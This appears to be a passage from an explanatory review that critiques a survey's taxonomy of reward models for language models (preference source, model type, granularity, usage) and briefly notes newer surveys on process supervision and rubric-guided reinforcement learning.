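|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Human or AI | Both |
| Type of model | Discriminative, generative or implicit | Discriminative, because a reward head produces a number |
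| Granularity | Outcome or process | Outcome, because the score covers the whole response |
| Usage | Data selection, policy training or inference | Inference, because it chooses between finished responses |

If the developer instead asked a chat model for a written verdict, the type would be generative. If the developer computed a score from a DPO policy's probabilities, the type would be implicit. Using the Skywork score in reinforcement learning would change only the usage, which would become policy training.

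The scheme usefully separates the type of model from its usage. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can be excellent at choosing between finished responses and still produce a poor policy. Separating the source of the preferences is also useful, because language models can pass their own biases on to the labels.

The survey's classification by granularity works less well. Zhong and colleagues define an outcome-level model as one that predicts the probability that an answer is correct, and give a loss for training it on right-or-wrong labels. A Bradley-Terry score is not such a probability, because only the differences between scores matter. Yet the survey classes a model that Yang and colleagues trained on preference pairs as outcome-level, and lists RewardBench as an outcome-level benchmark. Lambert's textbook avoids this confusion by treating ordinary reward models and models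 that predict correctness as different kinds.

The survey's introductory example is also untypical. In it, a reward model follows an instruction, ranks two responses for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, and picks the less harmful one. Zhong and colleagues describe this process as interpretable and traceable. That may be true of a judge that writes out its reasons, but an ordinary reward head returns only a number. (Readers should also be careful with the appendix, where the Bradley-Terry formula has a reversed sign. A response that leads by 1.5 would have a probability of 0.18 of being preferred, not 0.82. The training objective that follows it is correct.)

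The scheme's most important omission is the base model. Zhong and colleagues write that a discriminative model consists of a base model and a reward head, but they don't classify models by which base they use, its size, or its earlier training. The smallest Qwen3 model and the largest Llama model in the Skywork V2 series are in the same category throughout the scheme. They learned from the same preference data with the same loss, but their scores on RewardBench 2 differ by almost 23 points.

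The scheme also has no category for how the reward model relates to the policy, although a mismatch between their backbones can lead to poor results in reinforcement learning. A developer choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning would need this information as much as the type of model or the source of its labels.

### Newer and narrower surveys

Several reviews from 2026 cover only part of the field. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) cites a survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues of models that score each step of a solution. The survey's subtitle lists data generation, model construction and usage, much the same order that Zhong and colleagues follow for reward models in general.

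*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers rewards based on rubrics, written lists of criteria for a response. Zhong and colleagues mention principles written by people but give rubrics no section of their own. For the egg question, a rubric might require a time that leaves the yolk runny and a way to stop the egg from cooking further. This puts part of the standard in writing, so the grader doesn't have to infer all of it from preference pairs. The grader still has to recognize that "cool it under the tap" meets the second requirement, although the two share almost no words.
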